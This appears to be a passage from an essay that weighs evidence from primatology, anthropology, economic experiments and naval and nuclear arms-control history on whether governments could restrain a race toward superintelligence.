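### Ferguson's objection and Wilson's test

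The anthropologist Brian Ferguson, who wrote *Chimpanzees, War, and History* (2023), is the best-known critic of the view that chimpanzees evolved to kill their neighbours. He and others attribute the killings to human disturbance. People cut down forest, hunt, spread disease and sometimes feed the animals they study, and any of these could make chimpanzees more violent. If they are right, killings should be most common where disturbance is greatest, and should have increased as disturbance grew.

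Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, tested these predictions with records from 18 chimpanzee communities and four bonobo communities. Over a combined 426 years of watching the chimpanzees, observers recorded 152 killings by chimpanzees: 58 seen, 41 inferred from evidence such as bite wounds on a body, and 53 only suspected. That is about one seen or inferred killing for every four years spent watching a community.

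Most details of the chimpanzee killings fit the evolutionary explanation. Males made up 92 percent of the attackers, and nearly two thirds of the victims belonged to another community, even though chimpanzees rarely meet outsiders. In killings between communities, the attackers typically outnumbered the defenders by eight to one, which fits a tendency to fight only when the odds are good.

Wilson and colleagues then compared 16 statistical models of the number of killings in each community. The best model used only the number of adult males and population density. It had 6.8 times as much support as a human-impact model, which used past feeding, the size of the protected area and a disturbance score. Ngogo had the highest rate of killing, although its forest was relatively undisturbed and researchers had never fed the animals. At Bossou, the site that people had altered most, observers recorded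 no killings. The rate of killing did not rise over time.

This is strong evidence against a general link between disturbance and killing, but it does not rule out local effects. The disturbance score adds together five ratings, including habitat damage, hunting and the loss of predators, that were only weakly related to one another, so the total could hide the effect of one kind of interference. ProSocial World's *Chimpanzee violence explained* similarly objects that chimpanzees' dealings with the people around them have a long history specific to each place. The evidence for the two variables in the best model is also somewhat fragile. When Wilson and colleagues left out Ngogo, only density had a clear effect, and when they added suspected killings, only the number of males did.

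Killing rates also varied widely among the 18 communities, and three had no recorded killings. *Natural born killers* (2014), the University of Michigan's announcement of the study, therefore describes killing as "not inevitable" even among chimpanzees.

### Bonobos and the common ancestor

The comparison with humans depends heavily on which ape is chosen. In Weiler (2014), *Tribal violence comes naturally to chimpanzees*, the primatologist Frans de Waal accepts that chimpanzees are violent by nature but points out that bonobos are just as closely related to humans. Wilson and colleagues found one suspected killing in 92 years of bonobo observations; at the chimpanzee rate, there would have been about 20 seen or inferred killings. The difference between the species was statistically clear only for eastern chimpanzees, because western chimpanzees kill much less often.

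Bonobos also fight, however. Glowacki (2024), in *The evolution of peace*, cites a study of 92 meetings between bonobo groups at the Kokolopori reserve in the Democratic Republic of Congo. About a third involved physical aggression, and 15 percent ended with at least one injury. The title of another comparison, *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, also suggests that bonobos should not be treated as the peaceful ape.

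In August 2024, researchers at Kokolopori recorded the first death of a bonobo infant after an attack by another group. Four females and a male chased and attacked a mother, and soon afterwards a juvenile from the attackers' group was carrying her 52-day-old daughter. An adult female later looked after the infant, who died the next day. Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues (2026), in *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos*, regard the death as a by-product of the attack because nobody saw the attackers target the infant. They also note that bonobo groups meet peacefully more often when food is plentiful. Bonobos do fight neighbouring groups, but there is still no good evidence that they kill to weaken those groups.

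*A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* reports that chimpanzees and human hunter-gatherers have similar rates of killing between groups. Nobody can tell whether the two species inherited this from a common ancestor or evolved it separately, and even a close match between them would not settle the question.

In 2016, José María Gómez and his colleagues compared causes of death in more than a thousand species of mammals. From humans' position on the mammalian family tree, they predicted that about 2 percent of human deaths would come from violence by other humans, close to their figure for prehistoric bands and tribes. They also found that the level of lethal violence changed with political organisation. Their estimate covers every kind of killing, including infanticide and murder within a group, so it is much better evidence of an old capacity for violence than of an old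 habit of war.

### How foragers killed one another

In a simulation by Choi and the economist Samuel Bowles, war drove the evolution of altruism. To find out how deadly conflict between ancestral groups had been, Bowles gathered 23 estimates in 2009 from archaeological sites and studies of living or recent hunter-gatherers. On average, conflict between groups accounted for 14 percent of deaths. In his *Comment on Fry and Soderberg* (2013), Bowles stresses that his theory requires only that some groups fight some of the time and that groups with more altruists tend to win.

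Fry and Söderberg (2013) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*. They took 21 nomadic hunter-gatherer societies from a standard anthropological sample, so that they could not pick cases to suit an argument. They then listed every killing in the earliest good descriptions of each society, 148 in all. The Tiwi of Australia accounted for 69 of these, so the table shows them separately.

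| Reason for the killing | Tiwi | Other 20 societies |
|---|---|---|
| Personal dispute, including revenge on a particular killer | 24 | 50 |
| Feud between families | 0 | 6 |
| Execution of a group member | 0 | 3 |
| Execution of an outsider | 4 | 3 |
| Dispute between groups | 38 | 12 |
| Accident or starvation | 3 | 5 |

Of the cases where the numbers of killers and victims were clear, 55 percent involved one killer and one victim. Ten of the 21 societies had no recorded killing by two or more people acting together, and three had no killings at all. Only two of the 148 killings arose from disputes over borders or resources, which counts against the idea that people inherited a drive to fight over resources. Fry and Söderberg conclude that most of the killings were homicides rather than acts of war.

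The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Suppose that 30 of every 100 deaths in a society are killings, and that 12 of those come from conflict between groups. Most killings are then homicides, as Fry and Söderberg found, yet conflict between groups causes 12 percent of all deaths, close to Bowles's average. Fry and Söderberg counted killings without estimating total deaths, so their figures can't show how dangerous life was. The Tiwi, the only society in both samples, look exceptionally violent in Fry and Söderberg's count, but their share of deaths from group conflict is below Bowles's average.

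The disagreement also depends on what counts as war. If several men kill a member of another band because he killed their brother, Fry and Söderberg may treat this as personal revenge. Bowles would count it as conflict between groups, since for his model it matters only that members of one group cooperated in killing a member of another. His definition suits a question about natural selection, but motive matters a great deal for treaties, because compensation or a trial might settle a grievance against one man and would do little about a desire to dominate his whole group.

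Bowles thinks the 2013 sample understates ancestral violence. It leaves out settled hunter-gatherers, some of whom fought a great deal, and all its societies were at least nominally under the authority of states that tried to suppress fighting. These societies also lived in a far more stable climate than that of the Pleistocene, when sudden changes may have driven groups of strangers into one another's territory. He also found that Fry and Söderberg had missed four killings in a well-known study of the Andaman Islands. They objected that some of his figures included massacres of indigenous people by settlers. Bowles replied that only two of his 23 estimates included deaths in conflicts with people who were not hunter-gatherers, and that removing both would lower his average only to 13 percent.

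Bowles makes the stronger argument about sampling, at least for the distant past. Fry and Söderberg's evidence is more useful for judging how much human societies vary, since even the nomadic bands they studied range from no recorded killings to 69.

Skeletons offer evidence from before states existed, but researchers dispute how to interpret them. In 2016, archaeologists reported on hunter-gatherers who died about 10,000 years ago at Nataruk in Kenya. Ten of the twelve most complete skeletons showed signs of a violent death, they said. Critics replied that pressure from the soil could have caused much of the damage to the skulls and that the bodies might have been deliberately buried. Jebel Sahaba, a cemetery in Sudan more than 13,000 years old, was long the standard example of a prehistoric war. A re-examination published in 2021 found both healed and unhealed wounds on some of its 61 skeletons,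 which suggests repeated raids over many years rather than one battle.

The wounds at Jebel Sahaba are hard to reconcile with a peaceful past, whichever reading is right. According to *A massacre of early Neolithic farmers in the high Pyrenees*, researchers now consider the idea of a non-violent past disproved but still debate how much violence there was among hunter-gatherers. Bones rarely show who attacked or why, and they can't show how many neighbouring groups were at peace.

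### What peace requires

The anthropologist Luke Glowacki argues against sorting societies into warlike and peaceful ones. Many supposedly peaceful societies had nobody within reach to fight, or had neighbours too strong to resist. About 500 miles of barren coast separated the Copper Inuit of northern Canada from their nearest neighbours. The Semai of Malaysia, often cited as a non-violent people, live among stronger farming groups and teach their children to fear outsiders. The Hadza, the Mbuti and the !Kung, all in Fry and Söderberg's sample, also had more powerful neighbours. Glowacki would call relations between groups peaceful only if the groups deal with each other regularly, expect to settle disputes without violence, and don't depend on threats to keep the peace.

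By this standard peace is difficult, which Glowacki attributes more to incentives than to bloodlust. In societies without central authority, most war consists of small raids in which a few young men ambush one or two victims and go home, usually unharmed. The raiders gain status, revenge or loot, but their whole group suffers if the victims' relatives retaliate against whoever is easiest to reach. Both sides also lose trade and the use of land near the border. A single raiding party can start a war even if most people on both sides want peace.

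Glowacki finds only mixed evidence that resource shortages drive this kind of war, which often breaks out where land and food are plentiful. This partly supports the biological argument, because it suggests that men will fight for status and that prosperity alone will not end rivalry. But whether raiding brings status depends partly on what other people admire.

Glowacki identifies several conditions for peace. People must be able to tolerate strangers, which bonobos can do and chimpanzees mostly can't. They need something to gain from contact, such as access to a neighbour's water in a drought, or stone and tools from elsewhere. They also need shared rules about how to treat outsiders, so each side can predict what the other will do. When someone breaks the rules, his own group has to punish him or make amends before his act starts a war. In the Solomon Islands, long truces held despite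 strong temptations to fight, probably because each side badly wanted what the other had to trade.

Glowacki thinks cooperation between groups goes back at least 300,000 years, but that all the conditions for lasting peace came together only within the past 100,000. He thinks people evolved flexible behaviour and the ability to follow rules, rather than an innate capacity for peace, and used these abilities both to invent peace and to organise much larger wars.

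Imada and Mifune's commentary, *Experimental evidence suggests intergroup relations are, by default, neutral rather aggressive*, objects that Glowacki leaves out the option of doing nothing. If groups mostly ignore each other unless something provokes them, peace may be easier to keep than his analysis implies. Another commentary, *Evolution, culture, and the possibility of peace* (2024), agrees that peace is a cultural achievement and emphasises third-party mediation and leaders who can act for the whole group.

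### Neighbours who do not fight

Some groups of societies have met these conditions for a long time. *Societies within peace systems avoid war and build positive intergroup relationships* (Fry, Souillac and colleagues, 2021) defines a peace system as a cluster of neighbouring societies that do not make war on each other. Fry and colleagues identified 16, according to the Alliance for Peacebuilding's *Do Peaceful Social Systems Exist?*. Two examples are the tribes of the upper Xingu River in Brazil and the European Union. The Nordic countries have not fought each other for more than 200 years (UNC Greensboro, 2021).

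These cases are good evidence against the claim that human groups living side by side must end up at war. They include modern states with armies and long histories of conquest, so small numbers or isolation can't explain the peace. Fry and colleagues reasonably argue that the existence of peace systems proves that peace between neighboring groups is possible.

The cases are less informative about how easily other societies could do the same. The Independent Media Institute's *How Humanity Can Realistically Prevent War From Ever Happening Again* (2021) lists Aboriginal Australians as a peace system, but the Tiwi, who are Aboriginal Australians, had the most killings in Fry's own earlier sample, so the label can't be true of all of them. Some peace systems also make war on outsiders. Members may even get along partly because they share an enemy, which would be little help to countries trying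 to make peace with that enemy.

Peace between neighbours also differs from restraint that requires sacrifice. Sweden and Norway can live in peace without limiting their weapons or making a deal with a rival they distrust.

### From raiding parties to governments

Field studies of apes and small societies can show that violence between groups is old and that its frequency varies enormously, but they can't show how a government will decide on a treaty, because raids and foreign policy come about in different ways. Glowacki himself makes this distinction. In a society without central authority, individuals decide whether to fight, and nobody can stop them. A state can forbid its citizens to raid the neighbours and punish those who do. It can also weigh the whole country's interests, which raiders seldom do.

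This makes agreements between states easier in one respect, because a government can commit millions of people to a treaty that no band could impose on its young men. But a government can also order them into a war that few of them would have started.

Glowacki sees some similarities too. An authoritarian leader who controls the army may be able to start a war as freely as a raiding party can, and may want revenge or status that he can't share with the other side. States, like small groups, also can't be sure that a rival will keep its promises. These similarities give some reason to worry about unaccountable leaders, but they do not show that such leaders will reject an agreement when they can verify their rivals' compliance.

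## Experiments on competition and cooperation between groups

Researchers who study raids can rarely tell whether the raiders mainly wanted to help their own side, hurt the other side or impress people at home. Experiments can separate these motives by having strangers play simple games for real money, usually anonymously, and changing one rule at a time. If people want superiority for its own sake, they should harm outsiders at least when doing so costs them nothing extra.

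### Helping insiders and harming outsiders

Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *“In-Group Love” and “Out-Group Hate” as Motives for Individual Participation*, let players help their own group with or without harming a rival group. Two groups of three played each other, and each player received ten tokens worth two units of money apiece. If a player put a token into one pool, every member of his group gained one unit, himself included, so he lost one unit overall and his two companions gained one each. A token in the other pool did the same but also took one unit from each member of the rival group. Both pools cost him the same, but a token in the harmful pool extended his group's lead by four units, while a token in the harmless pool extended it by one.

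Players put almost everything they gave into the harmless pool. When members of a group could talk to each other beforehand, they gave more to their own group but did no more harm to the other group. An older version of the game has only the harmful pool, and people contribute to that too. So people who bear outsiders no ill will may still join a conflict if that is the only way to help their own side. This is mildly encouraging for a treaty that, like the one Soares described, bans only superintelligence.

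Evolutionary theory suggests that people should attack when they benefit from it, but these players gained nothing by hurting the other group. *Null results for the steal-framing effect on out-group aggression* describes an experiment that gave players a cue that an attack would benefit their own group, which had no detectable effect on aggression.

Players in temporary groups also have little reason to hate each other. Weisel and Böhm (2015) therefore recruited football fans and supporters of political parties for *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*. Most players were still reluctant to harm the other side, unless it was a group they objected to on moral grounds. That exception is worrying where governments describe their rivals as evil. Greater enmity also made players less willing to help the other side, even when it did not make them more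 willing to harm it.

Refusing to help another group is probably a more relevant kind of hostility here than harming it, because a treaty that benefits both sides requires each government to accept the other's gain. Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of hostility are connected. *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict* reports that players who had an opportunity to help outsiders became less inclined to harm them.

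*The Ontogeny of the Motivation That Underlies In-Group Bias* reports experiments in which preschool children already favoured their own group, but a desire to harm the other group appeared only after children turned six. The delay could mean that children learn hostility from the people around them, but it doesn't prove this, since some inherited traits, such as those of puberty, also develop late.

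In 2014, Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu pooled a large number of experiments on cooperation with insiders and outsiders. People cooperated more with insiders, by 0.32 of a standard deviation. If cooperativeness follows a bell curve, a random person dealing with an insider would be more cooperative than a random person dealing with an outsider about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if group membership made no difference. The gap arose mostly because people were more generous to insiders. They treated outsiders about as well as strangers whose group they did not know.

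People's bias toward their compatriots is small but widespread. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) had 18,411 people play a prisoner's dilemma with partners from their own country, from other countries or of unknown nationality. *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism* reports that participants in this study favoured their compatriots in 39 of the 42 countries, including Sweden and Nigeria. Neither the quality of a country's government nor its exposure to disease or world religions predicted how strong the bias was.

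This is good evidence for the biological argument's first premise, because a bias this uniform is hard to attribute to any one culture. But nations are too recent for people to have evolved a specific loyalty to them, so any bias they inherited must be one that can apply to groups formed later in history. The bias might also be weaker when others are watching. In an earlier experiment, *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies*, Romano, Balliet and colleagues (2017) found that concern for reputation made people more cooperative towards both insiders and outsiders.

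### Expecting others to compete

People might favour insiders because they care more about them, or because they expect better treatment from them. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, a review of these games, concludes that it is unclear how much each contributes. The distinction matters for AI restraint because a government can change a rival's expectations more easily than it can change what the rival's leaders care about.

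In a famous experiment reported in 2004, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross asked 48 male Stanford students to play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for small sums. The only difference between the two halves of the group was the game's name, which was the Community Game for one half and the Wall Street Game for the other. About two thirds of the Community Game players cooperated in the first round, compared with about one third of the Wall Street Game players. Staff in the students' dormitories had predicted who would cooperate and who would defect, but their predictions were no use. Trainee pilots in the Israeli air force responded to the name in much the same way, and their instructors predicted their choices no better.

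*Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* describes a 1974 experiment that used a label closer to treaties. People cooperated more when they thought the game represented "international negotiations" than when they thought it represented "economic bargaining".

These effects are too unreliable to base policy on. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* describes mixed results from changing the label, and *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports that players contributed more under the Wall Street name. That difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for what players expected of one another. Tore Ellingsen and his colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2012. In their experiment, the Community label increased cooperation when both players moved at once, but had no effect when one player moved first and the other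 saw that move. If the label had made people kinder, it should have worked in both cases. Instead, it seems to have changed what players expected from someone they could not observe.

Expectations can matter in a prisoner's dilemma only if many people would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit him. For such people, a game with the monetary payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma is a stag hunt, and believing that the other side will compete can be enough to make them compete. Two governments could race for this reason even if neither much wanted dominance. Talk of an inevitable AI race could make such a race more likely, although Ellingsen's result suggests that the talk would matter less if each government could see what the other was doing.

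### Talk and penalties

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". In 1992, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and the economists James Walker and Roy Gardner tested this claim with groups of eight students who shared a resource they could overuse, as fishing fleets can exhaust a fishery.

In the main version, each student had 25 tokens per round. A token invested elsewhere always earned 5 cents. A token in the shared resource earned 23 − *X*/4 cents, where *X* was the total number of tokens all eight players invested there. The group could earn the most by putting 36 tokens in the resource. Each token would then earn 14 cents, and together they would earn 324 cents more than they would have elsewhere. But any player could then raise his own income by adding more. Players who cared only about themselves would end up investing eight tokens each,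 or 64 in all. Each token would then earn only 7 cents, and the group's extra income would be 128 cents, about 40 percent of the maximum.

Left to themselves, the students did even worse than that. Ostrom and her colleagues then allowed some groups to talk, some to fine each other for a fee, and some to do both:

| What the players could do | Share of possible extra income | Share left after fines and fees |
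|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Fine each other, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Talk once and fine each other, under rules the experimenters set | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once and fine each other, under rules the players chose | 93% | 90% |

Talk alone more than doubled the share of the possible extra income that groups earned, even though the players' promises were not binding. When players could fine each other but not talk, they spent so much on punishment that they would have been better off without the power to fine. Groups that had agreed both on what to do and on how to punish violations did best, and they hardly needed to fine anyone.

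The experiment is strong evidence against the view that people can't restrain themselves without a ruler. It is weaker evidence about states that spy on each other and hide their weapons. Players who could impose fines also saw exactly what each person had invested, and nobody could refuse to pay. The students in Ostrom's experiment therefore had perfect verification and guaranteed enforcement, the two things that would be hardest to obtain in an AI treaty. They also belonged to a single group, with no national rivalry to overcome.

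### Avoiding a shared catastrophe

Overusing a fishery causes gradual harm, whereas the danger from superintelligence, in Soares's view, is a catastrophe that strikes everyone once somebody goes too far. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this kind of danger in 2012, with climate change in mind. Students played in groups of ten and could contribute chips to prevent a disaster in which every member would lose money. Before contributing, they could propose a target for the group and pledge an amount, but the pledges weren't binding.

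When players knew that 150 chips would prevent the disaster, most groups contributed enough. Uncertainty about how much they would lose made little difference. But when they knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips, cooperation collapsed. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes the same pattern across several experiments, with catastrophe "all but guaranteed" when players don't know the threshold.

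To see why, suppose each of the ten players would lose €15 in the disaster and a chip costs 50 cents. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the others have contributed 135, the last player can pay €7.50 for the missing 15 chips and save himself €15. He gains by contributing if the others contribute enough, so the game is a stag hunt. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Once the group has contributed 100 chips, each further chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €1.50 to the group but only 15 cents to the player who pays 50 cents for the chip. Each player therefore does better by not buying it, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

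This is probably the cooperation experiment most relevant to AI restraint, and its result is discouraging. Governments might cooperate even if they disagree about how bad the outcome would be, but nobody yet knows at what level of capability an AI system would become uncontrollable, so each developer can tell himself that the next step is probably safe. A treaty could give governments a definite point to coordinate on by setting a clear limit well below the likely danger. But Barrett and Dannenberg's players could also set their own targets, and under uncertainty they failed to meet them, so a treaty limit would presumably need inspections and penalties to enforce it.

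The comparison with AI is imperfect because the disaster in these games depended on total contributions, so a generous player could make up for a selfish one. If a single superintelligence is enough to cause catastrophe, one country's restraint can't make up for another's recklessness. Fear of a shared disaster still increases cooperation, since groups that face an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups that face none, according to the review of threshold experiments.

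### People playing at an AI race

Few experiments have studied an AI race itself. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play the role of companies competing for technological supremacy. They analysed the choices of 338 players, 44 percent of whom were South African and 11 percent Polish. Each player received £2 for taking part and could earn up to £5 more.

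In each round, both players chose a Safe or an Unsafe way to develop their technology. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an Unsafe choice one and a half steps, with a higher immediate payment. The race lasted at least five rounds and then ended at random, and the player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2. But the winner risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. This risk rose with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game.

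If both players make the same choice in every round, their average earnings in points follow from the rules:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 5 | 49 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 5 | 12 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the other player does. The other two versions are stag hunts. With a 60 percent maximum, Safe is the better choice for a player who is at least 68 percent sure that his opponent will choose Safe. With a 90 percent maximum, he needs to be only 3 percent sure.

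Players nevertheless chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both high-risk versions, compared with 64 percent in the low-risk one. At that rate, a winner in the 90 percent version had about an even chance of losing everything. A player could win with little risk by choosing Unsafe once and Safe afterwards, but this strategy cannot easily explain why players chose Unsafe more than half the time. The result supports pessimism about AI restraint, because people raced even when the risk far outweighed the likely gain.

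The experiment does not show why players raced. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns and found that players had more than twice the odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. This fits the idea that people compete because they expect others to, but the effect narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance in the type of analysis they had planned in advance.

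The claim in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, has weaker support. In the main analysis, the effect was significant in only one of the four models that included race position, where it applied when both players had just chosen Safe. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han also never had people play without a rival, so they can't tell how much of the risk-taking came from competition and how much from the appeal of faster progress and higher pay.

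The game left out most of what a treaty would provide. Players could see each other's every move but could not talk, make promises or punish anyone. The setback also harmed only the winner, whereas a catastrophe caused by superintelligence would harm the losers too. Adding communication and penalties to this race, as Ostrom and her colleagues did in their shared-resource experiments, would be a much better test of whether restraint can work.

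### Overconfidence, hormones and experienced negotiators

National leaders may differ from the people who sign up for experiments. In 2006, Dominic Johnson, who later wrote the evolutionary account of offensive realism with Thayer, published a study of simulated crises with several colleagues. Two hundred people played leaders of countries in a dispute over newly discovered diamonds. The players could build up their armies, negotiate or attack. Before playing, each predicted their rank among all 200.

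Most players expected to do better than average, and those who overrated themselves most were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often. Players with higher testosterone also expected to do better, but this was not true among men alone or women alone. The hormone may therefore have had no effect of its own, since men differ from women in many other ways.

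Later research casts doubt on a simple hormonal explanation. *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences* describes a large randomised trial that gave men either testosterone or a placebo. The hormone had no detectable effect on any of eight measures, including trust, generosity and willingness to compete. A single dose can't reproduce the effects of high levels over many months. But *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations* reports that testosterone in people's hair, which reflects longer exposure, did not predict how they bargained either.

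Overconfidence is the more serious concern. *Fortune Favours the Bold*, a modelling study of war, cites evidence that this bias gets worse in groups, organisations and states. A leader who overrates his country's chances of winning an AI race may reject a treaty that would benefit his country. Because this mistake comes from misjudging the odds, better information about a rival's progress might correct it.

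Evidence from people who negotiate for a living is scarce. In 2014, Brad LeVeck and his colleagues published a study of 102 policy and business elites, who averaged 21 years of experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy. They played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. The elites were more likely to reject low offers than students or the general public were, and those with more experience demanded even more.

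There are two possible explanations when a player rejects an offer of 20 out of 100. He might be competitive and value his lead over the other player, with *w* measuring how much he cares about it, as in the earlier stag hunt calculation. Accepting would leave him 60 behind, so he rejects the offer if 20 − 60*w* is below zero, which means *w* is above one third. In that stag hunt, a player with such a high *w* would not cooperate even if he were certain that the other player would.

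But he might dislike being treated unfairly without wanting to get ahead. If he minded being behind just as much but got no pleasure from a lead, he would reject the same offer, yet he would cooperate in the stag hunt once he was about 75 percent sure of his partner. So he could reject the offer from a motive that would make a treaty impossible, or from one that would only require the treaty to be fair. LeVeck and his colleagues favoured the second interpretation and concluded that global agreements depend partly on whether countries see them as equitable. That interpretation seems more plausible, because players in other games rarely harm outsiders when they have nothing to gain, but the ultimatum game alone cannot settle it. An AI treaty that froze one country's lead over another could fail under either interpretation.

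### What players can tell us about states

An obvious objection to this evidence is that students playing for a few pounds tell us little about governments deciding the fate of their countries. Losing the Community Game has no serious consequences for a player. Some of the studies used pilots, online workers or diplomats, which partly addresses the objection about students, but none had stakes close to those of an AI race.

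It is hard for proponents of the biological argument to make this objection, because their own case also reasons from individuals to states. If individual behaviour is no guide to what governments do, then evolved human nature is no guide either, and only the structural argument remains. If individual behaviour is a guide, proponents have to accept that people mostly decline to harm outsiders for no gain and that they cooperate much better when they can talk and punish cheats.

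A proponent of the biological argument could say that real threats bring out a hostility that never appears in a quiet laboratory, as Johnson and Thayer would expect of a trait that depends on circumstances. Experiments on individuals may also make cooperation between states look easier than it is. In 2003, Tim Wildschut and his colleagues pooled earlier experiments and found that groups deciding together were considerably more competitive than individuals playing the same games. This supports Johnson and Thayer's suggestion that collective decisions strengthen competitive traits.

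The stakes are the harder problem, because fear of destruction might make leaders more careful than players who risk losing £2, while the hope of permanent superiority might make them more reckless. No experimenter can offer such a prize. Governments that have limited their own weapons faced stakes closer to these, since misjudging a rival could have led them to lose a war.

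## Case histories: naval and nuclear limits

Great powers have several times agreed to limit weapons they were competing to build. The important facts in each case are what each side gave up, whether its own leaders and officers thought the weapon useful, how the parties checked on each other, how long the limit lasted and what ended it.

### Battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan planned large new fleets of battleships, which most admirals regarded as the decisive weapon at sea. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three navies scrap 66 large warships, built or partly built, totaling nearly 1.9 million tons. They included 15 American ships under construction, on which the government had spent more than $330 million.

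The treaty of February 1922 followed his plan with some changes. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of roughly 5 to 5 to 3 to 1.7 to 1.7. With a few exceptions, the five countries agreed not to start any new battleships for ten years. The United States finished two of its 15 ships, converted two into aircraft carriers and destroyed the other 11. One of these, the *Washington*, was about three-quarters complete when the navy sank it as a target in 1924.

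Japanese planners believed they were giving up something vital. They reckoned that an American fleet crossing the Pacific would have to be about one and a half times as strong as theirs to win. With 70 percent of American strength, Japan would face odds of 1.43 to 1 and could expect to hold out. At the treaty's 60 percent, the odds would be 1.67 to 1. The delegation's chief naval expert fought for 70 percent, but the navy minister overruled him because he thought Japan could never outbuild the United States. In return for Japan's acceptance, Washington and London promised not to add fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific.

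Budget pressures also made the agreement easier to reach. Congress was reluctant to pay for the American ships, and Japan's navy was consuming nearly a third of the national budget. But a government that gives up a weapon it values is still showing restraint, even if doing so also saves money.

The treaty had no inspectors. A battleship took years to build in a yard that foreign attachés could watch, so a secret fleet was hardly possible, but smaller violations were easier to hide. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit, and the British learned that the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* was one of them only in 1936, when it came into Gibraltar for repairs. The rivalry also moved to cruisers and carriers, where the limits were looser. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the pause in battleship building to 1936 and limited the smaller warships of the three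 largest navies.

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937. Japan began building the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built, that November.

Japan's departure from the naval treaty comes closest, of all the endings in this history, to what the biological-competition argument predicts. The treaty held back a rival with far larger shipyards, so Japan had a strong interest in keeping it. But many Japanese officers saw the lower ratio as a humiliation and demanded equality. In 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the American navy by about 70 percent, which left Japan much worse off than it had been under the treaty.

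Yet Japan had accepted the lower ratio for more than a decade. Its position changed because of a struggle at home. A nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, a few months after he pushed the London treaty through, and opponents of naval limits then gained control of the navy. Wounded pride helped end the treaty, but only after those who felt it most strongly had taken charge.

### Missiles and missile defence

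By the early 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite, so they could limit nuclear weapons without admitting inspectors. Later treaties became stricter as verification improved.

| Agreement | Main limit | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Two missile-defence sites each, later one | 1972–2002 | United States withdrew |
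| SALT I interim agreement | Freeze on launchers for long-range missiles | 1972–1977 | Expired, though both sides went on observing it |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 1988–2019 | United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I | 6,000 warheads each on 1,600 missiles and bombers | 1994–2009 | Expired |
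| New START | 1,550 warheads each on 700 missiles and bombers | 2011–2026 | Expired |

A country's missile defences give its rival a reason to build more missiles. If a defence can shoot down 80 of every 100 incoming warheads, a rival that wants 100 to get through has to launch 500. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at first rejected this argument for limiting defences. In 1967 he told President Lyndon Johnson that defences were moral because they saved lives, but five years later his government agreed to limit them.

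The Soviet Union probably gave up more than the United States did. The Americans opened their one permitted site in 1975 and shut it within months because Congress thought it a waste of money, while the Soviets kept theirs around Moscow. The Soviets also broke the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where it was not allowed. American satellites spotted it in 1983, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and tore the radar down. The treaty survived this episode, but the United States wanted a defence against countries such as North Korea. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 and withdrew six months later. According to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), Russian leaders have long believed that American missile defences threaten their ability to retaliate, and Russia's new nuclear weapons seem partly meant to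 compensate.

SALT I is evidence for the online commenter's complaint that missile agreements limited the number of missiles but not their quality. It froze the number of launchers but did not stop either side from putting several warheads on each missile, and both did so.

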